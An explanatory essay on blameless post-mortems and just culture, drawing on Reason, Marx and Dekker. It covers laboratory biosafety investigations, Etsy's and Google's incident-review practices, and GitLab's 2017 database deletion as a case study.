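# Blameless post-mortems and the investigation of laboratory accidents

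## Post-mortems, blame and laboratory safety: the basic ideas

A post-mortem is a written review of what happened in a failure, why it happened, and what will change as a result. In a blameless post-mortem, the people involved can describe their own actions in detail without fear of punishment. Software companies made the method popular, but its ideas come from research on accidents in aviation, medicine and other hazardous work. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also need it, because investigators there often depend on what workers are willing to tell them.

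Suppose a technician finishes working with a bacterial culture, takes off her gloves and notices a small tear in one fingertip. Her skin looks intact. If she tells her institute's safety staff, she can expect a form, a medical check and a conversation about why she did not change gloves sooner. If she keeps quiet, probably nothing will happen. But if she falls ill ten days later, an investigator will need to know about the tear, and only she can tell them. Even if she stays well, the institute may have missed a chance to learn something useful before anyone fell ill, for instance that a new batch of gloves tears easily.

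If she stays well, the torn glove is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A US National Research Council committee on safety in university chemistry laboratories found that data on near misses are often suppressed or distorted where institutions punish people over incidents (Medical Xpress, 2014). The committee recommended non-punitive reporting, in which people who report their own errors in good faith face a reduced penalty or none. APLU, an association of American public universities, reproduces this recommendation in its safety guidance.

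### Explaining an accident

An accident usually has several contributing conditions, circumstances that together made it possible, rather than the single "root cause" people tend to ask for. The British psychologist James Reason, who died in 2025, worked out much of the theory behind this view, including the first full account of a just culture. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributed several disasters to many factors that happened to coincide, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Many of these factors dated from long before the emergency. In the glove case there might be three or four contributing conditions, such as the bad batch, a rota that left the technician alone at the end of the day, and a habit on her bench of wearing one pair where the procedure requires two. Singling out one of them as the cause is a choice,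 and people usually choose whatever the last person involved did.

*A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook and Woods, 1998), the report of a workshop on patient safety, distinguishes two accounts of an accident. In the first story, a person erred, and the inquiry stops once it has found the culprit. The second story explains why the act made sense at the time and what made the error possible. Their best-known example is a Florida surgeon who amputated the wrong leg. In the first story he was careless, and the state revoked his licence in order to "send a message". In the second, the symmetry of the human body makes such mistakes a constant risk, hospitals have checks to prevent them, and in this case every check had broken down or proved ineffective. Cook and Woods could not establish why, since medicine had no independent body to investigate accidents as aviation does, and they had to work largely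 from press reports. A second story does not rule out individual fault, and they noted that the same surgeon had since reportedly been involved in a case concerning the wrong patient.

The first story is so persuasive because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by an outcome that the person deciding could not know. Once everyone knows which leg the patient lost, the missed warnings look obvious and the conduct looks like wilful disregard. Organisations can even write the bias into policy. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors. The type of error, the route of administration and the class of drug could together add at most 17 points. The outcome added 5 if the patient came to no harm and 70 if the patient died, and a nurse with more than 55 points could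 be dismissed. Even the worst-scoring mistake therefore earned only a written warning if it did no harm, while any mistake could lead to dismissal if the patient died.

### Blame, no blame and just culture

That hospital had what safety writers call a blame culture, which treats error as a personal failing and punishes it. Reason (2000) called this the "person approach", which attributes mistakes to forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. He contrasted it with a "system approach", which focuses on the conditions people work in and on building defences against the errors they will inevitably make.

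The case for punishment is that fear makes people careful. Marx quotes an explanatory note to the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which argues that people who know that inadvertent harm may bring a conviction have an extra motive to think before acting. This probably holds for people who knowingly cut corners, but it works much less well for slips, which nobody decides to make. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors rather than from making them. He cites a 50% drop in incident reports after the prosecution of air traffic controllers over a near miss, which fits his argument but is a single episode.

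A no-blame culture, at the other extreme, punishes nothing. Reason thought this neither feasible nor desirable. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) he pointed out that a small share of unsafe acts are egregious, such as sabotage or drunkenness at work, and that colleagues usually know who the habitual rule-benders are. If they were given an amnesty, the whole system would lose its credibility with the workforce. Marx had not come across any organisation, even among those calling themselves "blame-free", that would tolerate recklessness towards other people's safety.

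A just culture lies between the two. It leaves honest mistakes unpunished but punishes reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. Reason guessed that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He based the figure on experience, not a count, but if it is even roughly right, an organisation that punishes by reflex will mostly punish people who do not deserve it. In the term "blameless post-mortem", "blameless" describes only the review, and the organisation normally keeps some power to discipline. When the engineer John Allspaw brought the method to the online marketplace Etsy, he presented it as a form of just culture.

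### The line between error and recklessness

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who came to hospitals from aviation, turned the idea into a scheme that managers could apply. In a 2007 PSNet interview, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he divides conduct into inadvertent human error, at-risk behaviour (shortcuts that people have persuaded themselves are fine) and recklessness (choosing to put others in harm's way). His 2001 primer used slightly different categories, but it contains three scenarios from a hospital's blood service that fit this division well.

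- **Honest error.** A technologist on her way to the refrigerator stops to help a colleague, then takes out two units of donor blood instead of the two that the patient had stored for their own use. A computer warning exposes the mix-up before the blood goes out.
- **Risky habit.** A newly hired blood-taker knows she must label tubes at the bedside. The patient is annoyed by the bright lights, so she switches them off and does the labelling at the nurses' station, where she also labels a stranger's tube by mistake. The patient has a moderately severe transfusion reaction.
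- **Recklessness.** A technologist who dislikes her supervisor skips the second check that the supervisor should have made, and forges another colleague's initials in the box. The blood is the right blood and nobody comes to harm.

The forger was more culpable than the blood-taker, who was trying to be kind, but only the blood-taker's patient was injured. Marx's rule is to judge the choice and ignore the outcome, whereas the Texas points table does the reverse.

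The blood-taker is also the hard case for an investigator because she knowingly broke a rule, and many organisations that say they protect honest mistakes do not protect knowing violations. Marx asks whether she would have given the same account had she known that a knowing violation could bring discipline. She might instead have said that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the tube got its label. The hospital would then have learned nothing about bedside lighting or label printers. Such shortcuts are common. One American airline found a knowing violation of company policy in more than half of its maintenance mishaps.

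Reason used a decision tree to place an act on one side or the other. The investigator asks first whether the person intended the act and its consequences, then whether drugs or alcohol played a part, then whether the person knowingly broke a safe procedure and, if so, whether that procedure was available, workable and correct. If these questions don't settle the matter, the investigator applies the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone else from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the person's place and asks whether they would probably have behaved any differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blame has no useful role. Reason suggested also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

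The test is quick and does a good deal to counter hindsight, but someone still has to decide who counts as comparable. In the case of the torn glove, a jury from the technician's own bench, where everybody wears a single pair, would pass her, while a jury from a stricter laboratory might fail her for the same conduct. Reason saw a related problem in the 1988 rail crash at Clapham Junction in London. A technician had miswired a signal box in a way that a properly trained colleague would not have, so he failed the test. Yet he was hardworking and largely self-taught, and the inquiry put the underlying fault in his training and supervision. Reason's tree deals with this by asking next about gaps in training, selection and experience, but someone has to judge those too.

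Sidney Dekker, then at Lund University's aviation school, centred his criticism on who gets to decide whether an act is culpable. In his view, culpability is a judgement people make afterwards, not a property of the act. He gives the example of a European Union directive that barred states from taking legal action against people who submit incident reports, except in cases of gross negligence. The state's own courts decide what counts as gross. Dekker still wants accountability, but he wants it to look forward, to what needs changing and who must change it. A manager who finds a forged signature must still decide how to respond, and Dekker concedes that such judgements are possible. His point still holds, because a written definition of recklessness settles little until people know who will apply it. Marx partly agrees. He observes that everyone would consider a surgeon reckless for operating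 without scrubbing, while doctors on ward rounds skip hand-washing about half the time and keep their privileges because the local culture has come to accept it.

### Containment and the people who investigate

In a laboratory, the defences that Reason wrote about are called containment, meaning the equipment, rooms and procedures that keep a pathogen inside. A biosafety level (BSL) is a grade of containment from 1 to 4. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) summarises the American scheme, which institutions around the world use as a guide.

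| Level | Kind of agent | Example | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | *E. coli* | Standard good practice, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if inhaled, swallowed or in contact with skin | Influenza virus, HIV | Sinks, eyewash stations, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | May spread through the air and cause lethal infection | Tuberculosis | Ventilated safety cabinets, controlled airflow, sealed windows |
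| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne infection, life-threatening, no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | Isolated zone or separate building, air-supplied suits or cabinets, decontamination on leaving |

Each level in the table is the conclusion of a risk assessment, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explained in September 2026, and the same organism may call for different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. The table makes the levels look like labels on organisms, and the World Health Organization was worried enough about this misunderstanding to move away from fixed levels in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), which starts from a core set of precautions and adds to them as the assessed risk rises. The American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is explicitly advisory and not a regulation.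 This makes it harder for an investigator to decide whether somebody broke a rule, because the "rule" may be a judgement that the laboratory itself made months earlier.

A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through laboratory work when containment fails. WHO cites a review which found that human factors, not malfunctioning equipment, caused most recent ones, and concludes that the best-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". That conclusion is close to a first story, an account that stops at human error. But the contributing factors WHO goes on to list include missing procedures, inadequate risk assessments and insufficient training, few of which a technician at the bench controls.

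The first people to look into an accident are usually close colleagues. A biosafety officer oversees safety day to day. A biosafety committee reviews the institution's work with hazardous organisms and, according to WHO, acts independently but reports to senior management. In the United States these committees date from 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, began to require them for the genetic-engineering work it funded. They need at least five members, two from outside the institution to represent the local community. According to Resnik, most also oversee other dangerous work, such as the storage of deadly pathogens, though NIH policy does not require this. The funder and, for some organisms, a regulator provide oversight from outside the institution. US laws passed in 2002 control who may hold, use and transfer a list of especially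 dangerous agents, which now has 68 entries.

Reason studied successful reporting schemes in aviation and concluded that whoever collects the reports should have no power to discipline the people who send them. Few laboratories work that way. The biosafety officer works for the institution, the committee answers to its management, the regulator can stop the work, and the funder can stop the money. A technician who reports a torn glove is telling people who can affect her job, directly or through her employer.

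## Etsy and Google: how the blameless post-mortem began and how it is run

A software engineer who takes down a website also has to explain herself to people who can affect her job. But usually only her employer has any reason to punish her, so it can promise that nobody will. John Allspaw, an engineer at Etsy who later became its chief technology officer, described such a promise on the company's engineering blog in May 2012. Business Insider had just run a flattering article about how Etsy handled mistakes, and Allspaw wanted to explain how the company did it and why. He later reposted the essay on his own blog, Kitchen Soap, under the title *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

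Software teams had reviewed their failures for years, and some already tried to do it without blame. In *The Art of Agile Development*, Shore and Warden (2008) warned that aggressive blame might make people hide their mistakes or pin them on others. They tried to remember software consultant Norm Kerth's "Prime Directive", that everybody is doing the best job they can. Allspaw may have coined the term "blameless postmortem". A commenter on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* claims to have done so and links to the Etsy essay as "my post". His larger contribution was to tell engineers, in one short essay, what accident researchers had been saying about human error for decades.

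### What Allspaw took from accident research

Allspaw began by describing the usual ways of dealing with a careless engineer: fire him, keep him away from anything dangerous, or send him for more training. Dekker calls the belief behind these reactions the "Bad Apple Theory". It holds that an organisation can get rid of errors by getting rid of the people who make them. Retraining places the fault with the engineer just as dismissal does, though it seems kinder.

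Allspaw drew on Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, who described what people believe just before an accident. They think that what is about to happen is impossible, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the result they want is well worth the risk. The third belief includes people who knowingly take a chance, so Hollnagel was describing more than innocent slips.

The distinction between first and second stories came from *Behind Human Error*, a book by Woods, Dekker, Cook and two colleagues. Allspaw applied it to website outages, arguing that an action must have made sense to the person who took it, or they would not have taken it. This is nearly true by definition for decisions. It fits slips less well, since someone who hits the wrong key did not mean to hit it, but an investigator can still ask what the person believed was happening.

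He had written about root causes three months earlier in the Kitchen Soap post *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), whose title restates Reason's view of disasters. He wrote that engineers are especially drawn to a single cause because it looks like a bug they can fix for good.

### The argument for not punishing

Allspaw listed five things that engineers whose actions contributed to an accident should be able to recount in detail without fear:

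- what they did, and when
- what effects they observed
- what they expected to happen
- what they had assumed
- how they understood the sequence of events as it unfolded.

A computer's logs usually show what the engineer did and may show how the system responded. They don't show which part of the response she noticed, and only she knows what she expected and assumed.

The argument for protecting her is that an engineer who expects a reprimand has a reason to leave out details the company needs to work out how the failure happened. If nobody understands how it happened, it will happen again, to the same engineer or to somebody else. So a company that wants fewer failures should not punish the people who can explain them.

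The premise about silence is plausible, and Dekker's example of incident reports halving after a prosecution fits it. How much silence harms the company depends on the failure. The engineer's state of mind hardly matters if a disk wore out, but it may be the only thing that matters if she misread a screen. Allspaw overstates the last step when he writes that a lack of understanding "all but guarantees" a repeat, because engineers sometimes repair a fault from the logs alone, and some combinations of circumstances never recur. He needs only the weaker claim that the conditions behind the failure stay in place and the company has given up its best chance of finding them.

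He also needed an answer for managers who think that fear makes people careful. His answer was a cycle:

1. An engineer does something that contributes to a failure.
2. Managers punish, shame, blame or retrain the engineer.
3. The engineers who do the work and the managers looking for a scapegoat trust each other less.
4. Engineers stop giving details about what they did and saw, and start protecting themselves.
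5. Managers know less about how people do the work from day to day, and engineers learn less about hidden weaknesses.
6. Errors become more likely, because nobody can find those weaknesses. The next one starts the cycle again.

Most of the damage in this cycle comes after the failure that started it. Managers may get a full account of that failure, since the engineer is already in trouble, but then hear nothing about the next ten. They could even mistake the drop in reports for an improvement. Allspaw described harm from deterrence that a manager who punishes somebody is unlikely to see, but he offered no figures for the cycle and did not show that deterrence never works.

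Asked whether blameless post-mortems let people off the hook, Allspaw wrote "No", and then "Well, maybe", because it depends on what the phrase means. Etsy did not punish its engineers, but it did hold them responsible for making the company safer. They knew more about their own error than anyone else, so Etsy expected them to help design the fixes and teach colleagues how to avoid it. He found that engineers who felt safe were willing, and even enthusiastic, to be held accountable. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* reports a later talk in which he called this forward-looking accountability, much as Dekker does.

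The answer works for honest mistakes but does not fully cover recklessness. Allspaw wrote that people always have some discretion over what they do, that others judge their choices in hindsight, and that the engineers doing the work must tell the company where acceptable behaviour ends. He did not say what Etsy would do with someone who had clearly crossed that line. The company's later guide for people who run these meetings leaves out just culture and refers readers to Dekker. At Google, whoever writes a post-mortem assumes that everyone involved had good intentions. Etsy and Google could both safely assume good faith without establishing it, since few engineers want to take down their own website.

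### How the practice spread

Blameless post-mortems had reached the software companies Chef and GitHub by July 2014, according to InfoQ's survey of the practice, *Blameless Post-Mortems* (2014). Etsy helped by giving away Morgue, its program for tracking post-mortems. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* spread the idea much further in 2016 by telling other companies how Google's site reliability engineers (SREs) did it. SREs are software engineers who keep large online services running. The book's chapter *Postmortem Culture* cites Allspaw's essay and traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics. The book introduced some engineers to blameless culture, including The Friday Deploy's writer. A completely rewritten second edition appeared in October 2026.

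Google did not learn to write post-mortems from Etsy. Google's archive holds thousands of them and goes back to 2009. The two companies also run the process differently, with Etsy putting most of its effort into an hour of conversation and Google into a document and the repairs that follow from it.

### Calling a review and building the timeline

Google decides in advance which events require a post-mortem, so that nobody has to argue about it while a service is down. Common triggers are:

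- disruption that users can see, beyond a set threshold
- any loss of data
- an engineer on call having to step in, for example to undo a software release
- a repair that takes too long
- a failure of the monitoring system, which usually means that a person noticed the problem before the software did.

Anyone with a stake in the event may also ask for a post-mortem. Etsy's trigger is less formal. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* says the company holds a review after a significant incident whose outcome surprised people. In practice, the reviews cover a wide range of events. In *Architecting a Post Mortem*, Gallego (2018) reports having facilitated dozens of them at Etsy, on subjects from major site outages to coffee pots that overflowed in the morning.

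The people closest to the event then draw up a timeline. Daniel Schauenberg, an Etsy engineer, describes the steps in InfoQ's *Practical Postmortems at Etsy*. Engineers at Etsy worked out problems in a chat system, and Morgue automatically copied in everything they typed there during the outage. The people preparing the timeline added the graphs that engineers had been looking at, and tried not to cut anything too early. Schauenberg warns that even this timeline is biased, because it reflects how the people who prepared it experienced the event.

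### The meeting

At Etsy, a facilitator who had no part in the event runs the meeting. According to *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016), the facilitator reads the timeline beforehand, finds a note-taker, invites everyone the timeline mentions, and talks privately to the people others would usually blame. She reminds them that they were doing normal work on a normal day, and that they feel embarrassed only because they now know how it ended. Etsy trained its facilitators through three seminars, a workshop and shadowing, and more non-engineers than engineers took the course.

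The meeting usually lasts an hour, with 30 to 40 minutes spent on the timeline. People tend to propose fixes long before the group finishes it, so the facilitator asks them to write their ideas down and wait. The fuller story often makes the early ideas pointless. The group must agree on the timeline before moving on, because any fix will depend on it. The group then spends 10 to 15 minutes on wider questions, such as whether anyone had to improvise a tool, and 5 to 10 minutes writing down possible fixes.

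During the timeline, the facilitator asks "how" and avoids "why". Allspaw gave his reasons in *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, published on Kitchen Soap in 2014. It attacks a popular technique in which an investigator asks "why?" about a failure, then about each answer, about five times in all. In his example, a server failed because an engineer used an obscure part of it wrongly. She did so because she didn't know how to use it, and she didn't know because her manager hadn't trained her properly. These answers reveal two people's shortcomings, but not how the engineer used the server, how she had tested her work, or how much time she had. Asking "how did you go about it?" would have brought out those details.

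Allspaw calls the example a straw man, and someone skilled could steer a chain of whys somewhere better. Google recommends the technique in its template, but Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) add in *Postmortem Action Items* that ending the chain at a human being is very rarely productive. The two companies agree that the questions should not stop at a person, but they differ over the chain itself, which allows one answer at each step and drops the others. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson on how arbitrary the end point is. Investigators may stop at an event because it looks familiar, they know how to fix it, they run out of information, or it is politically acceptable and going further would embarrass the organisation.

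Much of the facilitator's skill lies in following up on casual remarks. These examples come from Etsy's guide, slightly shortened.

| A participant says | The facilitator might ask |
|---|---|
| "It seemed a little off." | What were you seeing or hearing at the time? |
| "So I decided to page the person on call." | Have you ever decided not to, in similar circumstances? |
| "I knew that I had to get it fixed before I left." | How did you know? Do other people stay late for this? |
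| "Usually when I press this button, the machine turns on." | Are there other ways to turn it on? |

She also listens for phrases such as "they should have" or "she failed to". Schauenberg calls these counterfactuals because they describe something that did not happen. An investigator who relies on them names a non-event as the cause and recommends "next time, do what you should". The facilitator also has to stop people from judging a decision by its result, the mistake the Texas hospital made with its points table for nurses.

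### One outage, told twice

To announce the guide, Etsy (2016) published an account adapted from the notes of a real meeting. An engineer whom it calls Phil had caused a nine-minute outage. When the facilitator asked what had happened, he said that he guessed he just hadn't been paying attention, and apologised to everyone. The others were relieved and ready to write "engineer error" in the report. The review could have ended with this sentence:

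> Phil caused the outage because he was not paying attention when he released his code.

The facilitator asked him instead to go back to the moment before the release and show the room what he had done. After a few minutes of questions, the group could have written this:

> Phil asked two colleagues to check his change, and both approved it. He waited for the automatic tests to finish and opened the results page, which the testing team had recently redesigned. Eight tests had failed. The page showed the number in small italic type, in a font that puts a slash through its zeros, so Phil misread the 8 as a 0 and released the code.

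The first version gives the company nothing to do except tell Phil to concentrate. The second points to the font, the reviewers who missed the fault, and a system that let an engineer release code that had failed its tests. Of these, Etsy's account mentions only the font as something to change. The second version also includes more detail about Phil's actions than the first.

The facilitator then asked how many people in the room had read the number as a zero when Phil first put it on the big screen. Most raised their hands, and she would have too. This was Reason's substitution test, done with Phil's own colleagues and the actual screen. Etsy chose the story to advertise its method, and few failures have such a neat explanation, but it still shows why an investigation should not stop at a confession. Phil sincerely but wrongly believed that he had been careless.

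Putting a sentence in a friendlier tone does not make it a second story. Google's book gives an angry call to rewrite a "complicated backend system" that keeps breaking, then a friendlier version, which ends by saying that future engineers will be grateful. The friendlier version is easier to read and explains that the maintenance manual is long and hard to learn, but it includes little about why the system keeps breaking. The Friday Deploy describes a worse misunderstanding, in which teams refuse to discuss what a person did because they say the culture is blameless. A team following that rule would not have asked Phil to open the page.

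### The written post-mortem

Google's engineers put the results into a standard template. Google's *Example Postmortem* is a completed template for an invented failure, in which news of a newly discovered Shakespeare sonnet increases traffic to a Shakespeare search engine 88-fold and the service goes down for 66 minutes. The "impact" section lists an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue. The "root causes" section describes two contributing conditions. The software wasted a little of its resources whenever someone searched for a word missing from Shakespeare's known works, which did no noticeable harm in normal times. The new sonnet contained such a word, and many people were searching for it.

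The template has headings for what went well, what went wrong, and "where we got lucky", which Google says is for near misses. In this case, a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts already had the text of the sonnet. A review that recorded only the damage would have left this out, and the next team might not be as lucky.

The example's timeline runs minute by minute and identifies people by their usernames. At 15:21 "jennifer" and "docbrown" decide how much capacity to add. At 15:34 somebody finds that the calculation was wrong by a factor of about ten. That entry names nobody, but a reader can easily work out whose calculation it was. The engineers conclude that the team is out of practice with this kind of failure, and schedule a rehearsal. So in a blameless post-mortem at Google, people can see who did what, and the company relies on them not to hold it against each other.

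In a chapter of its companion workbook, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, Google compares a bad and a good post-mortem of a real event. Maintenance software had erased the disks of a whole class of Google's machines around the world within minutes, because it treated an empty list of machines as "all of them". The bad version, which Google wrote as an example, blames one engineer alone and uses phrases such as "careless ignorance". One proposed fix is to make humans less error-prone. It appeared four months after the event and went only to the team. The good version, which Google did use, came out within a week. It explains the gaps in the design and proposes checkable changes, such as preventing any single operation from affecting machines in more than one category.

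### Action items

An action item is a specific change that the organisation agrees to make after the review. Lunney and colleagues ask for items that somebody can finish, with a clear way to tell when they are done. Asking engineers to check a database change before applying it is a poor item, because it depends on every future engineer remembering. "Add automated presubmit check for schema changes" is better. Each item has a priority and one owner, whose main job may be to find the right person to do the work. If users could see the failure, at least one item must have one of the two highest priorities.

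Lunney and colleagues write that lack of follow-up on action items is the most common shortcoming in the thousands of post-mortems Google has conducted. High-priority items close faster on average, but among items still open, the high-priority ones are almost as old as the trivial ones. Etsy expects engineers to finish a fix within 30 days, but Schauenberg admits that the company closed some that nobody had touched for a year.

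Google and Etsy disagree about whether a review needs to produce fixes. Google considers a post-mortem without action items "ineffective". Allspaw and colleagues at Etsy say that the goal is learning, that a good meeting may end without a single fix, and that facilitators should tell people that the same thing may well happen again. They worry about changes that people make just to feel they have done something, such as adding a graph to a dashboard that engineers already struggle to read. So they let a small group think over the ideas for a couple of days before it commits to any.

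This is quite different from the 2012 essay, which argued for sparing the engineer because the failure would otherwise recur. Etsy's tests of a successful meeting are modest too. At least one person should have learned something that will change their work, and at least half of those present should be willing to attend another. A meeting could pass both tests and leave the fault unfixed. Google's approach has the opposite weakness, since a team that must produce action items will produce them whether or not it has understood the failure. An organisation whose failures can hurt people would want Google's owners and deadlines for action items, along with Etsy's rule that nobody proposes a fix until the group has agreed on what happened.

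### Review and publication

At Google, a group of senior engineers reviews the draft. They check that the important data has been saved, the damage fully assessed, the causes examined in enough depth and suitable fixes proposed. Google treats an unreviewed post-mortem as if it had never been written. The document is then shared with everyone who might learn from it, by default the whole company and sometimes customers, without any information that could identify a user. Google's engineers discuss old post-mortems in reading clubs, and new recruits act them out as training exercises. At Etsy, Allspaw and colleagues consider it critical that post-mortems are open to everyone in the company, though they accept that not every organisation will be comfortable with this.

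Both companies also reward openness. In Quartz's *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Chad Dickerson, then Etsy's chief executive, said that people voluntarily wrote to colleagues to explain a mistake and warn others against it. At a Google company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how he had accidentally taken down a critical service for four minutes and quickly reversed the change. His peers gave him two small bonuses, and thousands of people, including the company's founders, applauded him.

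### What the method takes for granted

Allspaw and colleagues acknowledge that developing their guide at an online business influenced it. The influence extends beyond the guide's examples.

Etsy could promise an engineer that nothing would happen to her because hardly anyone outside Etsy would want to punish her. Allspaw and colleagues found that subtle social punishment also silences people, so even at Etsy the promise has to cover coworkers as well as managers. In his attack on the Five Whys, Allspaw wrote that people in other fields had lost their jobs, been banned from their professions and gone to jail over mistakes. A laboratory director can tell the technician with the torn glove that the institute won't discipline her, but can't speak for the regulator or the funder.

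Etsy's chat system and Google's incident software record much of what engineers type, and when. Some of this record is still scattered, and Google now uses AI to assemble timelines from chat messages, notes and typed commands, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE*. A company with such records risks little by trusting its engineers, because anyone can check an account against the logs. Phil could put the same page back on the screen, but nobody can replay the moment when a glove tore in a laboratory. Without logs, the investigator has far fewer ways to check the worker's account but needs it much more, which strengthens the case for protecting her.

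People learn to trust a blameless review by watching what happens to colleagues after small failures that do little harm, such as a nine-minute outage or an overflowing coffee pot. Frequent failures also let engineers see patterns. In December 2024, Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, acknowledged that learning from failures works when there is plenty of data but doesn't necessarily help anyone prevent something that has never happened. For some losses, such as breaches of privacy, Google wants no failures at all.

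They gave an outage from 2021 as an example. An automatic system wrongly calculated that a critical service needed far fewer computing resources than it was using, and scheduled a cut. The system waited several weeks so that somebody could object, but sent no notice of the cut. During those weeks the danger existed, but engineers had no failure to review. Google has since adopted methods that Leveson developed. Engineers use one to find such dangerous states before anything goes wrong, and another after an accident to find out why the controls that should have prevented it did not work.

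In a chapter of *97 Things Every SRE Should Know* (Stolarsky and Woo, 2020), J. Paul Reed suggests that software engineers should call their reviews "retrospectives" unless the outage killed somebody. Most of them never deal with a fatal outage, so they can write down who did what at which minute, what each person wrongly assumed, and how the team got lucky, and then send the review to the entire company. After a death, a prosecutor or a lawyer for the family would want that document. The employer can promise not to punish anyone, but it can't make that promise on behalf of the prosecutor or the family.

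## GitLab's deleted database, 2017: does the method work in software?

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On the night of 31 January 2017, one of its engineers accidentally deleted the site's main database. GitLab opened its working notes to the public while the site was still down. The fullest account is *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), which the company published ten days after the deletion.

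### What happened

GitLab kept the database on two servers. The primary handled all the traffic, and the secondary held a constantly updated copy so that it could take over if the primary failed. Times are in UTC.

- **About 17:20.** An engineer, whom GitLab called "team-member-1", copies the live database into a test environment. This happens automatically once a day, but he wants fresher data for an experiment.
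- **About 19:00.** The load on the database rises, apparently because of spammers. Many users cannot post comments, and the problem lasts for hours.
- **About 23:00.** The secondary has fallen so far behind that it can't catch up. To start again, engineers must empty its data directory and copy everything over from the primary. They empty it, but the copying program hangs without an error message. They change two settings and try again, and it still hangs.
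- **About 23:30.** Team-member-1 suspects that the failed attempts left files behind, and deletes the directory again. A second or two later he notices that he is working on the primary. He stops the command, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes are left.

The secondary was already empty, so the engineers looked for a backup. The folder that should have held the daily backups was empty too, because the backup program was too old for the database and had been stopping with an error. The receiving mail server had rejected the program's warning emails because they lacked a required signature. GitLab could also copy whole disks, but it had never switched this on for the database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough.

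That left the copies in the test environment, which GitLab had never meant for emergencies. The latest automatic copy was almost a day old, but team-member-1, the engineer who deleted the data, happened to have made another at 17:20. That copy was about six hours old and preserved most of the day's work. The test environment ran on cheap, slow disks, so copying the data back took around 18 hours. The site returned on the evening of 1 February.

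GitLab lost about six hours of changes to the database. In different statements, it gave the end of the gap as 23:25, 23:30 and midnight. It estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was safe because GitLab stored it separately, and customers who ran GitLab on their own machines lost nothing.

### The second story

The first story is that an engineer typed a dangerous command on the wrong server. That is true, but a manager who stopped there could only have told him to be careful or taken away his access.

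The second story starts with what he could see. The servers' names, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differed by one character. Emptying the directory was the right step on the secondary, and an engineer had already done it once that night. The copying program, which seemed to have hung, was waiting silently for the primary to start sending data. A colleague who wasn't there that night knew it did this, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's official documentation explained it clearly. The deletion would have done much less damage if the ordinary backups had worked.

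GitLab listed 15 repairs and also promised to improve its handling of abuse reports. These are the main conditions it found and what it planned to do about them.

| Condition | Planned repair |
|---|---|
| Engineers could easily mistake one server for another | Change the command prompt on every machine to make clear which one it is |
| Engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand, with poor instructions | Better documentation |
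| Backups failed without anyone noticing | Automatic monitoring, with a public dashboard |
| Nobody was responsible for testing the backups | Automatic test restores, and an owner for the safety of the data |
| The newest automatic copy could be a day old | A copy every hour |
| A false abuse report had led staff to schedule an employee's account for deletion, which added to the load | A better system for handling such reports |

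GitLab decided against blocking dangerous commands. It argued that a safeguard on one command protects only against that command, and that engineers are better off if they can make a mistake and recover quickly.

To find these conditions, GitLab used the Five Whys, the technique that Allspaw had attacked. Its first chain went from the outage to the deletion, the stalled copying, the extra load, the employee's account and finally the internet troll who had reported the employee. This supports Allspaw's objection, because the chain did not cover how an engineer could mistake one server for another, though GitLab fixed that problem anyway. The second chain, about the slow recovery, was more useful and ended with the finding that nobody was responsible for testing backups.

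GitLab (2017) wrote in its first public account, on 1 February, that frustration had set in by the time of the deletion. Team-member-1 had said earlier that he was about to sign off because it was around 23:00 where he was, but he stayed when the copying problem appeared. He was not the engineer on call, according to *The benefits of transparency*, Increment's interview with GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij. The full post-mortem leaves out the late hour and the frustration, and none of the 15 repairs deals with when a tired engineer should hand over to somebody else.

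### The engineer and the audience

Several minutes before the monitoring system raised an alarm, team-member-1 told his colleagues in the company's chat rooms that he had made a big mistake.

The engineer had qualified for promotion to senior developer just before the outage, and GitLab promoted him anyway. That March, with his permission, GitLab (2017) published its reasons and announced that everyone who had worked on the outage would get a commemorative T-shirt. The promotion shows that the promise not to punish was real, though it was easy to keep because he was valued, he had owned up at once, and nobody had been hurt.

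He had put his full name in the public notes and argued that leaving it there was the most transparent choice. Sijbrandij eventually persuaded him to remove it. GitLab decided to remove names in future because other engineers might be uncomfortable with the exposure. The template in GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022) says that a root cause can never be a person and suggests terms such as "engineer on-call". Google leaves usernames in its post-mortems, but their readers are mostly colleagues, whereas anyone can read GitLab's.

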